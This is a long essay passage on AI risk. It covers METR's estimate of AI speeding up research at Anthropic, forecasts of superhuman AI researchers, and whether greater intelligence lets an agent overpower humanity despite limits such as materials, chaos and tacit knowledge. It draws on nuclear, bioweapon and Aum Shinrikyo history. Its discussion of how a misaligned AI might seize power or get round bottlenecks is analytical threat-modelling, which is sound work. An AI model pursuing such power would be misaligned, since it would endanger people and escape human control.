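In its main measurement, METR uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
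| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, although it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told it of "signs of life" that this might change soon. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

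Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks and the estimates of progress in methods, so readers must take METR's word on the points that matter most for forecasting. METR had some reason to be cautious, because it depends on companies for access and one of its team members received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

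METR's conclusion also covers only scores on well-specified tasks, where AI has improved most, so it doesn't show that AI research as a whole is going twice as fast. Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

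Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues started from the estimate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This follows from METR's figures, since 80 per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They estimated that this put AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid progress, published in 2025.

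All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would keep the AI and dismiss its human researchers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though the group urges companies and governments to slow it.

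Several methods support these dates. One extends the recent trend in research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gives July or September 2027. A second extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated and gives late 2027. A third extends staff reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. The group also ran its main simulation many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

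The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, directly or through METR. The simulation may also be wrong. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of it gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. The result could be chance, but keeping only the runs that match it assumes that the rest of the model is sound. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

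### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he argues that people drew too much from them. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, raising experimental compute to twice its usual trend speeds up progress by 1.24 times without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive should give them more experiments to run.

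That makes it harder to say what AI has caused, since its help may be the reason for buying the extra compute. A company can copy an AI researcher immediately, but it has to wait for factories to make chips. If the acceleration depends on both, chip production will limit how far the loop can go.

Tadepalli next questions the reports from staff. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees used emoji to say how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October the reported figure was 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra noticed that they fit her estimate of ten. Tadepalli tests a lower figure, 7, by asking what the company would give up to keep its AI. He calculates that it would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experimental compute. His figures for researchers fit a simple rule in which a company willing to give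 up a share f of them has a speed-up of

1 / √(1 − f).

With f = 0.98, this gives about 7. Such a company would already be very close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet do the most important work alone.

OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of headcount, or 30 per cent of the team's compute, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. With f = 0.4, the rule gives a speed-up of about 1.3, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This is lower than the full effect of AI because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

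Other estimates fall between 1.3 and 12. In a survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). Anthropic stated that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from this that AI had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

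A controlled experiment is more convincing than any of these, but the only one so far is small. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers do many things besides speeding up scripts, so the gain across their whole job is probably smaller.

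If the effects of compute and help from AI multiply, Tadepalli's figures of 1.24 and about 1.11 give 1.4. This is well below METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic but equal to its estimate for models from all developers. His account can therefore explain the industry's acceleration, but it can explain Anthropic's only if the true figure for Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range. He adds that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be surprising if better in-house AI decided who led.

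His remaining objection applies even if METR is exactly right. The report is about AI's contribution to AI research, and a Superhuman AI Researcher need not be good at law, medicine or running a factory. To become Top-Expert-Dominating AI, it would have to learn those fields, and perhaps only the people and companies working in them have the data. The AI Futures Project models this step as more AI research. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck there plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. METR's judgement tests and Epoch's trials of office work give the worry some support, since models did poorly in both at work that a computer can't score.

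Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has long defended later dates for similar reasons. In 2025, the year Kokotajlo's group published its scenario for 2027, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work around 2045. He doubted that better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, because progress also requires more compute and experience from the wider economy.

### What the dispute leaves of "centuries or never"

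The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Erdil are about 18 years apart. That gap is very large for anyone deciding what to do about AI now, but both dates fall within the first 30 years of a 300-year period. Tadepalli rejects superintelligence in 2027 in his title, but nothing in his argument implies that it will take centuries.

The trend would have to slow about fortyfold for AI to take 300 years to reach tasks that take a person a working year. From Naam's pessimistic starting point of 12 minutes, that target is 13.3 doublings away, so each doubling would take 22 or 23 years, compared with seven months at METR's original rate. Raising the target to a career of 80,000 hours adds only 5.3 doublings, or about three years at the original rate.

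A better argument for "centuries or never" than slow growth is therefore that machines will stop improving at some ability that top experts have, even if they can complete ever longer software tasks. Judgement is the obvious candidate, because training works best where a computer can check the answer. Recent results show that models are weak at judgement, but not that they have stopped improving. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, the best score rose steeply in about a year. A permanent barrier would become much more believable if scores on tests like METR's new ones stayed flat for a decade while the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling.

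## What intelligence is and how far it gives power

Forecasting whether AI will match the smartest humans doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but assessing the claim that intelligence gives power does. Some common definitions of intelligence already include success at getting things done, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. Under other definitions, it is a factual claim that may be false.

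### Definitions that include success

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To express this mathematically, Legg and Hutter model an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

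The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer can describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

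The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on intelligence tests, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could change how the same agents rank.

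Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked before would score higher. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, meaning how well an agent steers events towards the outcomes it prefers, across many kinds of problem, relative to the resources it uses. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes Kurzweil's similar definition of intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

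If intelligence means any of these things, more intelligent agents are by definition better at getting what they want, including doing harm if they want to. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts running into this problem when someone asked him what intelligence was. He answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

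Legg and Hutter's formula does not have this consequence, because it averages over all environments, and Stalin did extremely well in one, the Soviet Communist Party of the 1920s. An agent's means are also part of the environment, so the head of state and the equally intelligent prisoner from the start of this discussion can have the same Υ but very different amounts of power. Even a definition based on success therefore makes the power claim true only on average, or when other things are equal. It does not determine whether a very intelligent agent with few means would beat a less intelligent one with many.

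### Intelligence as a property of a mind

To test whether intelligence gives power, we need a definition of intelligence that leaves power out. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen outcome. Anyone can score predictions by checking them against events. A brilliant weather forecaster would forecast just as well in prison if she still got the data. Steering is harder to separate from the means a person has, because someone in a locked cell can't steer much.

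As minds get better at predicting the same events, their predictions will increasingly agree, because there is only one reality to predict. But they can get better at steering events toward their goals without coming to share those goals, just as two skilled generals can be on opposite sides of a war. Greater intelligence may therefore make an agent more capable without making it any more or less likely to want to do harm.

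From here on, "intelligence" means skill at reasoning, learning, predicting and planning, including reasoning about other people. It covers more than an IQ test, which doesn't measure the ability to persuade opponents. Intelligence is a property of a mind, and whether it gives power is a question of fact.

### The case that intelligence is decisive

Yudkowsky argues briefly that intelligence gives power in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Five million years ago, our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. Nobody watching them would have guessed that their descendants would set off nuclear explosions or edit DNA. People invented guns, so Yudkowsky says that those who object that intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". People also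 invented money, which works only because they go on believing in it. When people say charisma matters more than intelligence, he replies that charisma is also in the brain.

In this looser version of the power claim, a sufficiently intelligent agent can acquire whatever means it lacks. Russell makes the same point by comparing humans with chimpanzees, a closer relative whose brain is a third or a quarter the size of ours.

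It is hard to predict how a smarter opponent will win. *Belief in Intelligence* considers what it means to believe that Kasparov is a great chess player if you can't predict his moves. A weak player would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. But the belief still has content, because it lets you predict who will win. According to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, smarter AI systems will be harder to predict move by move, but it will be easier to predict that they achieve their goals. So being unable to describe how a superintelligence would defeat humanity doesn't show that it couldn't.

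That is a sound reply to anyone who demands a detailed plan. It does not show that the superintelligence would win, because our confidence in Kasparov comes from his record in a game with fixed rules. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case for intelligence. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another review of the book, points out that both players can see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI trying to seize power would start with far less than governments and large companies have. The review adds that a person can easily avoid losing badly to a chess program by running a second copy and playing its moves.

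Chess players can put a rough price on unequal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the strength of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, at about 3,500 on the Elo scale and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. If one player is d points ahead of the other, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

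AlphaZero is rated 800 points above a grandmaster rated 2,700 and should score 99 per cent against them. If it started without a knight, which players usually value at three pawns, and each pawn were worth 200 rating points, its lead would shrink to 200 points and its expected score to 76 per cent. Without a rook, worth five pawns, it would score about 24 per cent, and without its queen, worth nine, about 0.3 per cent. These figures are rough, because the value of a pawn in rating points varies with the player and the position. But they show that skill can make up for a shortage of means only up to a point, and a player with only a king left cannot give checkmate at any level of skill.

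### What accumulated culture contributes

Katja Grace, the lead author of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, thinks that Yudkowsky's story about our ancestors credits the wrong thing. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage does come from intelligence, but mostly that of the people who lived between Alice's time and his, and who shared and preserved their discoveries. Without those discoveries, Grace writes, human-level intelligence gets you a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

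In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that was a local staple, but didn't know how to prepare it safely. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't grown up in a culture that taught people how to live there.

Yudkowsky could reply that culture is a product of intelligence. Chimpanzees have had as long as we have to accumulate knowledge, and they have accumulated very little. Some difference between their minds and ours must explain this, even if it is mostly a talent for language and imitation. But that difference can't explain the later growth of human power, because people with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for some 96 per cent of that time.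 This fits the view that human minds were necessary for our dominance but nowhere near sufficient.

It is less clear what follows for AI. The philosopher Neil Levy, who also thinks that cumulative culture is central to human success, concludes in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that AI systems relying on processing power without the support of culture are unlikely to outcompete us. But the language models of 2026 do have that support, since they learn from a large share of everything people have written. Grace expects AI to be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile, and probably at coordinating too, so she thinks her objection leaves AI at least as likely to outperform us as the usual argument does. Her objection does imply that an AI could surpass one human without surpassing human society.

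Grace illustrates the difference with the Manhattan Project, on which about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs. It took that much work even with von Neumann's help. She argues that the project's success gives no reason to expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to make a better weapon by itself. Such a machine might contribute a lot to one research project.

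She allows an exception for fields in which progress depends on the few most capable people. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve those of difficulty 10 either. The first machine to solve one will have overtaken all of human society while being only slightly better than the best human. AI has since come closest to this in mathematics, though OpenAI needed about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

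The Manhattan Project also shows that the people who work out how to do something may not decide whether to do it. Understanding AI notes that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who worked on the bomb, and Alan Turing, who broke German codes, gained little political power from the war. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. Truman did not see the petition before the bomb fell on Hiroshima. The scientists' intelligence had greatly increased how much harm could be done, but the American government controlled the bomb.

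### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Grace's other main objection is that the value of extra intelligence depends on the task. She calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult already plays it perfectly. Forks have very little, because most of their value comes from having prongs on a handle, although a superintelligent designer might improve them faster than people do.

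Some hard problems also leave little room for improvement, such as forecasting the weather, which is chaotic. If small errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise will extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. The real gain would probably be smaller, since errors at small scales grow faster. Understanding AI suggests that wars, elections and living organisms may be similar, so even very clever planners would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. Their "best wild guess", quoted in the review, is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA.

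Nobody knows yet who is right about biology, but the weather example shows that a problem too complicated for people can also be hard for something much cleverer.

Other tasks leave a lot of room to do better than humans. People are terrible at mental arithmetic because they can hold only a few digits in mind, so machines could be expected to overtake them. Speed is valuable wherever thinking is the slowest part of the work. In a contest, extra skill keeps helping as long as the opponent doesn't match it. Grace points out that the opponent often will. She imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before. Many ways of causing harm are contests against a defender, so an attacker's absolute intelligence may matter less than its lead over whatever the defender is using.

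### What differences between people show

Intelligence does not seem to decide which people hold power. Grace cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is useful but too little to bring great power. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who become rich and famous through their minds, such as comedians and songwriters, do it by impressing an audience rather than by making cleverer decisions than everyone else.

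Sweden has unusually good evidence on this because for decades its army tested the cognitive ability of nearly every young man at about 18. The men took the tests before their careers began, so success can't have caused their scores. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared the scores of more than a million men with their later jobs. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. About one Swedish man in six was therefore at least as clever as that chief executive, but hardly any of them ever ran a large company.

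The same chief executives were in the top 5 per cent on a measure that combined cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and social skill. Those psychological traits are also in the brain, as Yudkowsky would point out, so the result supports a broad reading of "intelligence" better than a narrow one, although height is harder to include.

Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians are on average cleverer and better leaders than the people they represent. This held even in comparisons with their own siblings, so family background can't be the whole explanation. Intelligence evidently helps people win office, but it is one advantage among several, and many voters are cleverer than the politicians they elect.

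*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, 2023) examined about 59,000 Swedish men. Cognitive ability rose with pay up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above average, higher than about five-sixths of the population. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

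In the Swedish data, average ability stopped rising with pay among the highest earners. This is stronger evidence than an imperfect correlation would be, because an imperfect correlation alone need not produce a plateau. If ability and pay had a correlation of 0.4 at every level and followed the usual bell curve, men two standard deviations above average in pay would average 0.8 above in ability, and men three above in pay would average 1.2 above. The plateau suggests that luck, family or other traits separate the rich from the merely well paid.

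High pay in a peaceful, well-regulated country is not the same as the capacity to cause harm. A clever Swede who wanted more power would have to get it through elections, promotion or trade, all of which require other people's consent. These studies also don't show what someone willing to break the law might do.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to income between individuals but strongly related to prosperity between nations. Richard Trevithick, who built some of the first high-pressure steam engines, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a world empire. The national comparison is weaker than it sounds, because measurements of national IQ are poor and prosperity itself raises test scores through schooling and nutrition. Trevithick still illustrates how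 one person's intelligence can make other people powerful.

### Whether small differences tell us about large ones

People who think intelligence is decisive can reply that all humans are nearly equal in intelligence. If so, comparing a chief executive with a bus driver would reveal little about a machine as far beyond both of them as they are beyond a mouse. Wind may decide a race between runners who finish within a second of each other, but speed would still matter if they raced a motorcycle.

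Grace doubts that humans are so alike. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateurs and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800. Machines took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997. Both findings suggest that the range is wide. But chess ratings reflect years of practice as well as ability, and a wide human range doesn't rule out an even wider one above it. AlphaZero is already several hundred points above the best human.

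Extending the Swedish results to machines would be a mistake in either direction. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, as Legg and Hutter note when they explain why machines need a different measure. A score of 100 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 50, and an IQ of 10,000 would be meaningless. We therefore can't use a trend across the human range to predict what happens far outside it. One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. They probably couldn't, which suggests that intelligence matters a great deal up to some level, even if other things matter more beyond it. The human data can't show whether intelligence becomes decisive again at some level far above ours.

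### Multiplying intelligence by a thousand

The disagreement becomes easier to see in a model with only two inputs. Suppose that an agent's capacity to cause harm, H, depends equally on its intelligence I and its means M, that both start at 1, and that circumstances stay fixed. Economists often use a family of formulas for combining inputs of this kind:

H = (½Iᵖ + ½Mᵖ)^(1/p).

The number p sets how easily one input can replace the other. When p is 1, they are perfect substitutes and H is their ordinary average. As p approaches 0, H becomes √(I × M), a Cobb–Douglas rule. When p is −1, H is the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/I + 1/M), and the scarcer input matters most.

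| How the inputs combine | Intelligence × 10 | Intelligence × 1,000 | Intelligence × 1,000,000 | Both × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500.5 | 500,000.5 | 1,000 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | just under 2 | just under 2 | 1,000 |

Making the agent a thousand times as intelligent multiplies its capacity for harm by about 500 if intelligence can replace means, by about 32 under the Cobb–Douglas rule, and by less than two under the harmonic mean. In the last case means are a bottleneck, and no amount of extra intelligence will raise H to 2. Nobody knows what a thousand times as much intelligence would amount to, so the individual numbers have no meaning outside the model, but the differences between the rows are still meaningful because they come entirely from how the inputs combine.

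Yudkowsky would answer that means don't stay fixed. An intelligent agent can use what it has to get more, as people did when they invented guns and money. Suppose the agent's intelligence stays at 1,000 and, after each round, its means grow to equal the H it has just reached. H then passes 500 in the first round if the inputs are perfect substitutes, in the fourth under the Cobb–Douglas rule, and in the tenth under the harmonic mean. A bottleneck of this sort delays the agent but doesn't stop it. Ten rounds might take an afternoon if the agent is copying software, or a century if it is building factories.

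But this assumes that the agent can turn its success into the particular means it lacks, and that nobody takes them away. Grace separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that if Charlotte starts with more control over the world than David, she may well end up with an even larger share. The second is that Charlotte will overtake David because she is cleverer, even though he starts with more money, allies and legal rights. Grace knows of no reason to believe the second claim in general. David can use his larger resources to try to stop her, and he can hire clever people or machines of his own.

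Different rows of the table fit different kinds of harm. Finding a software flaw mostly takes thinking, so intelligence can replace a good deal of money and staff. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and even a genius can't build one without either. Designing a pathogen may be like finding a software flaw, while making and spreading it looks more like building a bomb.

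## Know-how, materials and time as limits on harm

An agent that wanted to do harm might know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it. It might lack the materials or a practical skill that nobody has written down, or it might have to wait months for an experiment to finish. Hardly anyone denies that such limits exist, but people disagree about how long they would hold back an agent far cleverer than humans. According to the looser version of the power claim, such an agent would find a way round them.

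### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it would not transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he expects extra intelligence to run into similar shortages. He lists five:

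- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
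- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow many projects down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei was writing about the good that AI could do, and some of these limits are weaker when the aim is harm. A new medicine has to go through years of clinical trials, which a weapon maker can skip. The medicine also has to help most patients without hurting them, while an unreliable weapon can still kill many people. But other people will try to stop an attack, which is a human constraint that a drug company doesn't face.

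The first limit is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a project needs R years of thinking and W years of waiting for experiments. If an AI thinks s times as fast as people, the project takes

T = R/s + W.

Suppose a project takes ten years, six of thinking and four of waiting. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish it in just over four years. Thinking a million times as fast would save only another three weeks. To finish much sooner, the AI would have to shorten the waiting.

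Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but he thinks AI will increasingly find ways round them, except for physical laws. It might invent laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* thought even this too cautious, and could not see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a way exists in any particular case, so each limit needs its own evidence.

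### What chaos makes unpredictable

In 1814, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos makes such certainty impossible for any mind with imperfect measurements, however intelligent it is.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. A ball bounces between three round disks, and every bounce multiplies the uncertainty about its position by about five, which is a little more than two doublings. If the uncertainty at launch is e₀, then after n bounces it is

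eₙ = e₀ × 5ⁿ.

Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce, when the uncertainty has grown to several centimetres. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, delays this only until about the twelfth bounce. (5¹² is about 240 million, which turns the width of an atom into 2.4 centimetres.) A cleverer player would do no better, because the rules of the game are already simple and the limit is how precisely the player can place the ball.

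Errors in weather forecasts grow in the same way. Vonich (2025) traces the idea of a limit of about two weeks on forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. AI has not clearly removed that limit. According to Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, Selz and Craig found that tiny errors grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere. Such a model could make the weather seem more predictable than it is.

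Heninger and Johnson suspect that human behaviour is partly chaotic too. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. If it does, even a superintelligence would struggle to control a particular person for long, because it could not predict their response to everything it said.

A good reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* is that a competent planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Readers of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued similarly that people usually control a situation by avoiding the parts they can't control. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not.

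For the power claim, this means that chaos limits some kinds of harm much more than others. An arsonist doesn't need to predict the path of each flame, but a plot that requires a head of government to make the right series of decisions over five years depends on predicting those decisions. An intelligent agent would probably avoid such a plot in favour of something cruder.

### Skill that is hard to write down

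Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and the recollections of bomb designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They concluded that if all design work stopped and the old designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", even if every document survived. Anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them.

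According to an article in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

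The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an American experiment of the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the weapons laboratory at Livermore hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. The laboratory considered their design workable, though they did not have to build anything. Clever people with a good library can therefore do without a lot of secret knowledge, at least on paper.

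Wigner's colleagues were also right that the materials would be hard to get. Making the plutonium and enriched uranium took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money, and Los Alamos only a few per cent. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon: the fissile material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. Intelligence could substitute for some of the specialists and perhaps some of the management, but not for the rest.

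Biological weapons need far less material, so know-how matters more. For *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes and studied the archives. She found that development was slow and expensive and rarely achieved what its sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms react to small differences in how people handle them, which makes experience especially valuable. Her 2012 article of the same title adds that even gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success, because the experts also had to work well together.

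These programmes are an imperfect guide to the future. Most took place in the last century, and their sponsors were armies, which wanted weapons reliable enough to use in war. A group that only wanted to kill a lot of people could use less reliable weapons.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo mostly failed

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and tried to hasten it. It had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and trained scientists. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

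This fell far short of what the cult wanted. Its biological programme failed completely and caused no known deaths, although Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive by any non-state group yet discovered.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult to find out why (*Aum Shinrikyo*, 2012). Part of the answer is that Asahara's absolute authority made it easy to start and fund ambitious projects but distorted how the cult developed them and judged their progress. Danzig also pointed to experience. He said at the launch of the first edition that biology requires a "hands-on feel" for the work, while a trained chemist can more often follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

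The case is good evidence that money and scientific training are not enough, but much weaker evidence that a well-run group would fail. The cult's worst problem may have been that nobody could safely tell Asahara the truth, which has little to do with biology. Bleek also found that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A patient group that learned from its mistakes might have got further, and an AI adviser could help such a group spot those mistakes if its leaders listened.

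### AI's help with questions and with laboratory work

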